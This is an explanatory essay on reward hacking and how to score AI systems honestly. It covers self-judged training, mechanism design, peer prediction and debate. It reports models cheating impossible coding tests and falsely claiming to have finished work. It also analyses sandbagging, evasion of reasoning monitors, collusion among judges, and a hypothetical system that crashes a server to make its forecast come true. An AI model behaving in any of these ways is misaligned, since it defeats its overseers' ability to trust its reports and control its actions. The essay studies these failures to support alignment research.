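Training a model on its own judgments can make its errors harder to detect. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct solutions. Training then favoured the answers it had accepted. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

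The accuracy was that low because Zhou had prevented the model from reasoning before it answered. This matters because the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy is

(1 − a)f − am

where a is the accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The gap can therefore never exceed 1 − a. When Zhou let the models reason, their accuracy was 76% to 88%, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points instead of 74. A designer faces the greatest risk on tasks that the model mostly gets wrong, which are often the ones where training has the most to offer.

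Zhou then showed the trained model's answers to other judges that had played no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself (Qwen3, 4 billion parameters) | 65% | 91% |
| Larger Qwen3 (14 billion) | 57% | 77% |
| Llama (8 billion) | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma (12 billion) | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of the small Qwen3, Llama and Gemma, which must all accept | 44% | 55% |

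The new errors also fooled the other judges, so the model hadn't merely learned its own judge's quirks. If the panel's members had accepted wrong answers independently of one another, the panel would have accepted about 24% of them before training and 47% afterwards. The panel therefore failed at first largely because its members made the same mistakes, but by the end each member was so easy to fool that an independent panel would often have failed too.

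Training directly against the panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The errors also became more convincing to the larger Qwen3 judge, which wasn't on the panel. When Zhou repeated the original experiment with a Gemma model, the inflation appeared in three of five runs, so it isn't inevitable. All the models were small, and the same numbers may not hold for the strongest ones.

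### Tools that work against their users

A tool could also leave a loophole open on purpose. Bowkis and colleagues set this danger aside because their argument relies only on tools making honest mistakes.

There is good evidence that models deceive the people or programs checking them when a score is at stake. Eight of the agents in Chen's study tried to mislead their reviewer. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of attempts GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. In all these cases the models were apparently trying to get credit for the task they had been given.

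It is a much bigger step to suppose that a tool would weaken a metric so that another model could exploit it later. On the evidence here that is only conjecture, though none of these studies was designed to rule it out. Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring or report only its favourable runs. Such an agent could also behave well while it was being watched, so a low rate of detected cheating would be weak evidence of how it behaves at other times.

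Designers' best chance of telling a deliberate fault from an honest mistake is often to read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. Chen's search for cheating relied on this. In September 2026 OpenAI reported in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning, compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

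OpenAI says models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them, so it shows what Astra can do when asked, not what it tends to do. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Several experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would adopt and extend its design until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

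If a model's reasoning becomes less readable, it is harder for designers to tell how the model earned its score. If they built their testing tool from the same model, it is also harder to tell why the tool reported that nothing was wrong.

### Ways to make the tools more independent

The most effective remedy in Zhou's experiments keeps the same judge but changes the order of its steps. When the judge was told to recompute the answer before deciding, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers, apparently because the submitted answer influenced its calculation. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2%. Hiding the submitted answer completely worked about as well, and also prevented the inflation when Zhou used this method for the training reward.

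Answering each problem before judging worked so well because this judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself. In a programming test that picked the judge's favourite of 16 solutions, answering first cut the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 38 to 23 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the optimizer would also accept those mistakes even after answering first. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found smaller benefits for judges that read both text and images. Answering first made them reject 13% more wrong answers, and an instruction to decide conservatively made them reject 25% more. That instruction helped one judge by almost 23 percentage points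 and slightly harmed another.

Using a rival company's model as the judge helps somewhat. In Zhou's comparison, the share of wrong answers that Llama accepted rose by 9 points after training, while the share that the trained model itself accepted rose by 26. But when Zhou trained a Qwen model against a Llama judge from the start, the judge's pass rate still ended up 40 points above the true accuracy. A rival's model is most useful to the designer when the optimizer has never trained against it, so using its verdicts as a reward gives up some of the benefit.

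A weaker model is probably less able to carry out a hidden plan, which makes it attractive as a guard against sabotage, but it is also easier to mislead. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that one natural safeguard, having two strong models argue the case before the judge, helped human judges but not weaker AI ones. A weaker model may still be useful as a teacher. Goel and colleagues found that a strong model trained on a weaker one's answers improved more when the two made different mistakes.

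Nobody can persuade an ordinary program. When Zhou replaced the judge with a program that compared each answer with the correct one, the inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by 3 points. But programs also have blind spots. A weak test accepts the same wrong solution every time, so its errors don't average out as random ones do. Plesner and colleagues, whom Zhang cites, found that random errors did little damage at rates of up to 15%. Still, a program's faults differ in kind from a model's, so a program and a model are less likely than two models to miss the same thing.

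People can check a sample of what the tools approve, but small samples miss rare problems. A random sample of 50 of Chen's 1,601 methods would have had about a 30% chance of including none of the 39 confirmed cheats. Model judges can't replace much of this checking. Zhang cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of correct labels an evaluation needs. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn that having models evaluate models adds uncertainty unless the results are tied to human or task-based checks.

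Spot checks also catch only the problems people can recognize, and Bowkis and colleagues share Wentworth's worry about the problems that remain after training on human approval. They add that models may make mistakes no reviewer would expect. In their example, an agent names the file for a test of hidden intentions "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Outside auditors have less reason than the developer to want a good result, and they can look for failures that the developer never listed. That search is valuable because Chen's agents had nothing to optimize where no benchmark existed. But an auditor who runs Petri with the same Claude judge gets the same blind spots, whoever pays for the audit. Goel and colleagues recommend that developers publish a model's answer to every question as well as its total score, which would let an auditor measure how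 much models' mistakes overlap and choose a judge accordingly.

Auditors would still need time, because some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days. By contrast, each repair Chen's agents tried took about half an hour to train, so they could try hundreds. Despite their results, Chen and colleagues think alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

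## Rules that make intended behaviour pay, in place of patches

Better tools help designers close loopholes, but closing one usually leaves a system with just as much to gain from exploiting another. In the drug-patent simulation, an extra month without a competitor was worth as much after 58 patches as before the first. *Mechanism design*, a branch of economics, addresses these incentives directly. The designer assumes that participants will pursue their own interests and use their private information, and looks for rules under which this leads to the intended result.

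A second-price auction is the standard example. The seller wants people to bid what the item is worth to them, and the rules make that each bidder's best strategy. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at $1,000 gains nothing by bidding $800, because the lower bid can lose them the painting but can't reduce what they pay if they win. Bidding $1,200 only adds the risk of paying more than $1,000.

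A rule is *incentive-compatible* if each participant does best by behaving as the designer intends. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) applies this idea to reinforcement learning by treating the reward function as a payment rule, which makes reward hacking a failure of incentive compatibility.

Incentive compatibility is a weaker requirement than the unhackability that Skalse and colleagues studied, because an incentive-compatible metric can rank bad policies in any order as long as the intended policy scores highest. But the guarantee then applies only to the highest-scoring policy, and training may end with one that scores much lower.

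### What no honest rule can achieve

The *revelation principle* simplifies the search for good rules. If any set of rules leads to an outcome, so does some rule that asks participants for their private information and makes honesty their best answer. Suppose a bidder in an ordinary auction, where winners pay their own bids, values a painting at $1,000 and would do best to offer $800. The auctioneer could instead ask for the bidder's true value and place the $800 bid on their behalf, so the bidder would have no reason to lie. Designers can therefore consider only rules that make honesty the best answer, and can conclude that a result is impossible if none of these rules achieves it.

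*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends the principle to AI agents whose aims and abilities are unknown. An agent acts as well as reports, so the rules must make it both honest and obedient. They must also deter it from combining dishonesty and disobedience, for instance by pretending to be weak and then doing something dangerous.

Their analysis of *sandbagging*, or deliberately failing a test, shows a limit of such rules. A strong model can pretend to be weak, but not the reverse. Suppose stronger models are more misaligned, and a developer wants to let a weak model spend up to $800 but a strong one only $700. The strong model can fail the test to get the $800 limit. The best policy of this kind is then a single limit for every model, so testing adds nothing. If stronger models are better aligned, the ideal limit rises with ability, so a strong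 model has no reason to fail, and testing works as well as knowing every model's abilities and aims. A developer who doesn't know which case applies can't tell whether the test is worth running.

### Paying for an honest forecast

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event is 70% likely. A natural rule is to score the forecast by the probability it gave to whatever actually happens. A report of r then scores 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) on average. An honest report of 70% scores 0.58 and a report of 100% scores 0.70, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

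The *Brier score* fixes this by squaring the error. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the forecaster loses the square of the difference between the report and the outcome. With a belief of p, the expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if r equals p. If p is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected loss of 0.21 and reporting 100% gives 0.30, so honesty is best. A rule like this is called a *proper scoring rule*. It removes the gain from every exaggeration at once, however capable the forecaster is.

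The guarantee holds only if the score is the forecaster's sole incentive. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) studies the conflict that arises when a confident report also wins an agent more autonomy. Suppose a system may act without approval whenever it reports at least 90% confidence, and this freedom is worth as much to it as a 0.1 improvement in its Brier score. If its true confidence is 70%, reporting 90% worsens its expected score by only 0.04, so it gains by lying. Multiplying the score by 100 would remove the gain from this lie, but a system with 88% confidence would still gain by reporting 90%.

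### When part of the work can't be measured

A forecast can eventually be checked against the outcome, but some job duties never produce anything measurable. Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 analysis of pay covers jobs that include such duties. They discuss teachers, whose pay can depend on pupils' test scores but not on how curious the pupils become.

Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary willingly works 40 hours, split evenly between test skills and curiosity as the school asks. The value of the teaching is the square root of the product of the hours spent on each, which is √(20 × 20), or 20. The school then offers a bonus for test scores. The teacher works 50 hours, all on test skills, and the value falls to zero. In one version of Holmström and Milgrom's model, where the work is worthless if the unmeasured part gets no attention, the best bonus is zero.

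A fixed salary works because the teacher has reasons to teach well without a bonus. But a model in reinforcement learning learns nothing from a flat reward, as the access-control experiment showed. The equivalent of a fixed salary is to leave the metric out of training and rely on habits the model already has from human examples and other training. A weak incentive corresponds to a short training run or a heavy penalty for straying from the original model.

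Such restraint is good advice only if the AI system already does the task fairly well. The advice becomes more relevant as agents gain tools, because in Wang and Huang's model the number of unmeasured qualities then grows.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing jobs so that one worker does the measurable tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest for a fixed wage. Similarly, a developer could train one model hard on passing tests and have a second model, never trained on that reward, check whether the code is readable. This would fail if the developer then used the second model's verdicts as a training reward, because those verdicts would become another metric to exploit.

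### Scoring reports when nobody knows the answer

*Peer prediction* tries to reward honesty when no outcome will ever show who was right. The simplest alternative, rewarding people for agreeing with one another, discourages anyone with an unusual experience from reporting it honestly.

Suppose a restaurant has a 90% chance of being good. Diners enjoy 80% of meals at a good restaurant and 20% at a bad one. Someone who has just had a bad meal there should still think the next diner has a 62% chance of enjoying theirs. If a review site paid diners for agreeing with each other, this diner would do best to report a good meal.

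Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed turning each report into a forecast of another person's report and scoring it with a proper scoring rule. In our example, a good review becomes a 78% forecast that the next review will be good, and a bad review becomes a 62% forecast that it will also be good. If other diners are honest, our diner's expected Brier loss is 0.237 for an honest bad review and 0.265 for a false good one, so honesty is the better choice even though the diner expects the next review to disagree.

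The site has to know all these probabilities in advance. Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) removes that requirement. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and they earn a reward if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others think it is, so they should expect the group to underestimate it.

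### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied the idea to language models. Several models answer a question. Another model, which they call the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer, first without help and then after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is

log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer)

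If the second answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 40%, the model that wrote it scores log 4, or about 1.39. The expert never decides which model is right. If all the models share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an *equilibrium*, meaning that no model gains by changing its behaviour while the others stay honest. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher score on average. With a large and varied group of models, an approximate version of the result holds even if their prior beliefs differ.

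In one experiment, researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction, using an expert model with only 135 million parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge model.

Model judges did worse than guessing when they faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction got better at telling honest from deceptive models as the size gap between the expert and the participants widened, and it still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert depends on the other model's answer, while an expert able to solve the problem alone hardly needs it. An honest answer therefore helps the weak expert much more, and a misleading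 one does it more damage.

Other results in the same paper make it doubtful that this would hold for the strongest models. If it did, designers might not need overseers that improve as fast as the systems they oversee. The correlation between scores and correct answers was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters but −0.16 with one of 7 billion, so training with the larger expert could have favoured wrong answers. The researchers suggest testing several experts on questions with known answers, but that helps only if those questions resemble the ones nobody can answer. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

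The gap is also narrower than it sounds. The expert was tiny, but the other participants were usually about as strong as the model under test, and their answers supplied the information about the truth. The models also trained on a fixed set of ranked answers, so they could not search for answers that exploit the score.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied peer scoring to judges instead. Three models of about 7 billion parameters accepted another model's answers as right or rejected them as wrong. The reward for each pair of judges is calculated from a table that counts how often they gave each combination of verdicts. Suppose that out of ten answers, both judges accept four, both reject four, and each accepts one that the other rejects. The table's determinant is 4 × 4 − 1 × 1, or 15. The method multiplies the determinants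 from two batches, so two batches like this one give a reward of 225. If a judge accepts everything, one row of the table is all zeros, so the determinant is zero and the judge gets no reward.

After ten rounds of adjusting the judges' verdicts, their majority vote reached 87% on a set of science questions, compared with 78% for the best alternative. On MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, it reached 71% instead of 60%. It also improved from 18% to 23% on GPQA, but random guessing among the four options would score about 25%.

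However, a judge that reversed every verdict would receive the same reward as an honest one, because both determinants become −15 and their product is still 225. The reward encourages judges to be informative but doesn't ensure that they are honest, so the convergence results assume that the judges stay close to a truthful starting policy.

### Agreement without truth

Participants may find an equilibrium that the designer didn't intend. If every diner in the restaurant example writes a good review whatever they ate, each has a Brier loss of about 0.05, compared with an average of 0.19 when everyone is honest. Nobody gains by being the only honest reviewer, and the reviews contain no information.

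Something similar happens when developers reward a language model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained this way on science problems. On one problem about a sucrose solution and another about a spinning wheel, the model worked out the correct answer in its reasoning but then gave 0 as its final answer. Every attempt gave 0, so every attempt got the full reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a sudden jump in this kind of reward coincided with a collapse in accuracy on other questions.

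*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training drives a model towards whichever answer it already thought most likely, right or wrong. According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), encouraging the model to explore all answers equally can keep the correct answer possible but can't make it more likely than a wrong majority answer. The method does sometimes work. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) looks for conditions under which majority votes can replace a verifier, and describes the question of when the method works as unsettled.

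The peer-prediction scores avoid the simplest version of the problem, because an answer that is always the same doesn't help an expert predict anything it couldn't predict already. But models could still coordinate on something informative and irrelevant. Suppose every copy of a model worked the seventh word of the question into its answer. For an expert too weak to foresee the pattern, one copy's answer would be very useful for predicting another's. Qiu and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this, because it assumes that a deceptive model only alters its own private answer.

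How well the method works also depends on how many participants are deceptive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored better. The method worked better with a much smaller expert, though results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. In training, the participants may all be copies of one model, so if that model learns a deceptive habit, they all have it and no honest majority remains.

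Chen, Zhu and colleagues assume that their judges' reports are independent once the truth is fixed, because the judges run separately. But running models separately doesn't make their mistakes independent, as the failure of Zhou's panel of judges showed.

Collusion doesn't require a plan either. In *PROVE* (2026), an agent with no evidence about a peer's work earns 10 points for a correct verdict on it. If the peer is right with probability p, accepting earns 10p on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so accepting without looking is the better choice whenever the peer is right more than half the time. The designer can penalize accepting harmful work, but the penalty has to exceed about 11 points in this environment, and the required penalty grows without limit as the peer becomes more reliable. Very large penalties are also a problem because a few rare events then dominate the training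 signal.

### Debate

*Debate* gives the participants opposite interests, so they gain nothing by colluding. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two copies of a model argue before a human judge, with one winning whatever the other loses. They expected lying to be harder than exposing a lie, which would make telling the truth the best strategy.

For example, suppose one debater claims to know the sum of 1,048,576 numbers, and the other says the claim is false. The first must then state the sum of each half. If the total was wrong, either the two sums don't add up to it, which the judge can see, or at least one of them is wrong. The opponent picks a wrong half, and the first debater splits it again. After 20 rounds one number is left, which the judge can look up. The judge has done 20 additions instead of about a million, and a false total always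 loses to a competent opponent.

Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe this class is much larger than NP, the class of problems whose solutions a judge could quickly check alone.

Perfect play is a strong assumption, since an honest debater might need an impossible amount of computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, later weakened this assumption with versions of debate in which the honest side needs only a manageable amount of computation, even if the dishonest side uses far more. A remaining problem is *obfuscated arguments*, in which a debater splits a false claim into many plausible parts and nobody can find the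 faulty one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 paper by the same researchers, addresses this by having the opponent estimate how likely each part is to be true instead of locating the fault. The honest debater then needs about as much computing power as its opponent. The proof requires stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

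All these versions work only if the argument ends in something the judge can decide correctly. The argument about the sum ends in a number on a list, which the judge can check. A debate about the thirty-year school plan might end in a claim about how today's five-year-olds will live as adults, and the judge would have to guess. In the earlier measurements of debate, a judge did little better than guessing against a much stronger model, which is a reason not to rely on the theory alone.

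### What the designer has to know

The strongest results in mechanism design often assume that the designer knows a lot. Bergemann and colleagues prove that with two or more agents, a designer can make any feasible behaviour an equilibrium by scoring each agent's report against the others'. To do this, the designer must know what every possible kind of agent believes about the others, observe whether the agents did as instructed, and impose unlimited penalties. Even then, the agents might settle on a different equilibrium, and the researchers leave collusion to future work.

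Another of their mechanisms shows what can happen when an assumption is slightly wrong. A weak monitor observes how far a stronger system's aims differ from the designer's, perhaps by reading its reasoning, and picks from a menu of rewards, each of which cancels a particular bias. A monitor with its own bias would like to misreport what it observes, so that the strong system serves the monitor's aims. To prevent this, every reward also makes certain extreme actions attractive, but only to a system whose bias the monitor has misreported. The monitor would lose more from those actions than it could gain by lying, so it tells the truth. The designer needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias.

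The proof assumes that the monitor observes the bias exactly. Suppose an honest monitor underestimates it by 0.05, on a scale where the right action always lies between 0 and 1. In the same model, the strong system will then take the extreme action, which is meant to deter the monitor from lying, in 5% of cases. In the paper's illustration, that action is 1.8, when the right one would have been between 0.95 and 1.

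The designer may also be wrong about what influences the agent. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that an incentive has no effect unless it enters the agent's decision, however the designer describes it. Training partly avoids this problem, because it reinforces whatever behaviour is rewarded, whether or not the model understands the rules. But Bergemann and colleagues note that the same process can teach concealment. If developers retrain or remove models whose misconduct they detect, they are left with models that misbehave only when oversight is weak.

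### Actions outside the rules

A scoring rule also works as intended only if the forecaster does nothing but forecast. Suppose an AI system predicts whether a server will fail today, believes the chance is 70%, and has access to the server. Reporting 70% gives it an expected Brier loss of 0.21, but crashing the server and reporting 100% gives it a loss of zero. The Brier score is still proper and the report is accurate, but the designer overlooked that the system could crash the server.

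*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that designers can't avoid such omissions. It compares a reward function to an employment contract. Contracts are usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete, because nobody can specify the right behaviour for every situation. If a warehouse pays a worker for each box carried across a room and someone leaves a vase in the way, the worker walks around the vase even though the contract doesn't mention it. Laws, customs and common sense fill the gap, and the worker knows that an employer or a court would take them into account.

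A robot trained on the same reward has no such background unless someone provides it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI systems that can interpret an incomplete instruction as people do, with the help of the norms around it. Today's language models have learned far more about those norms than the systems of 2018 had, but a model that has learned a norm may still break it when doing so earns more reward. Developers who trained a model to respect norms would also need some way to score its interpretations, and the model could exploit that score like any other.

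### Does this end the race?

For some tasks, a good mechanism ends part of the race between metric designers and AI systems. If the outcome will eventually be known, and the forecaster can't influence it and has nothing else at stake, a proper scoring rule permanently removes the incentive to exaggerate. A more capable forecaster can then raise its expected score only by forecasting better. Debate may offer something similar for claims that break down into steps a judge can check.

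In other cases, designers who use a mechanism still have to keep up with AI systems, because the mechanism's assumptions can fail. A model that crashes the server or copies its peers has found a loophole in the mechanism, and the designer has to notice it and change the rules. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) gives a guarantee for an agent that chooses when to ask for human oversight. It presents the guarantee's conditions as specifications that the designer must meet by setting the right costs and penalties. Finding the right values is the same kind of work as repairing a metric.

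Designers may still find these rules easier to work with than patched metrics, because a theorem gives them an explicit list of assumptions to check. A designer who uses peer prediction knows that collusion and shared mistakes are the main dangers. Before training, the designer can plant a few colluding models and see whether their scores rise, or measure how often the judges make the same errors on questions with known answers. These tests can't reveal an action that the designer left out of the mathematical model, so if a system has access to the server, someone still needs to ask what else it could do there.
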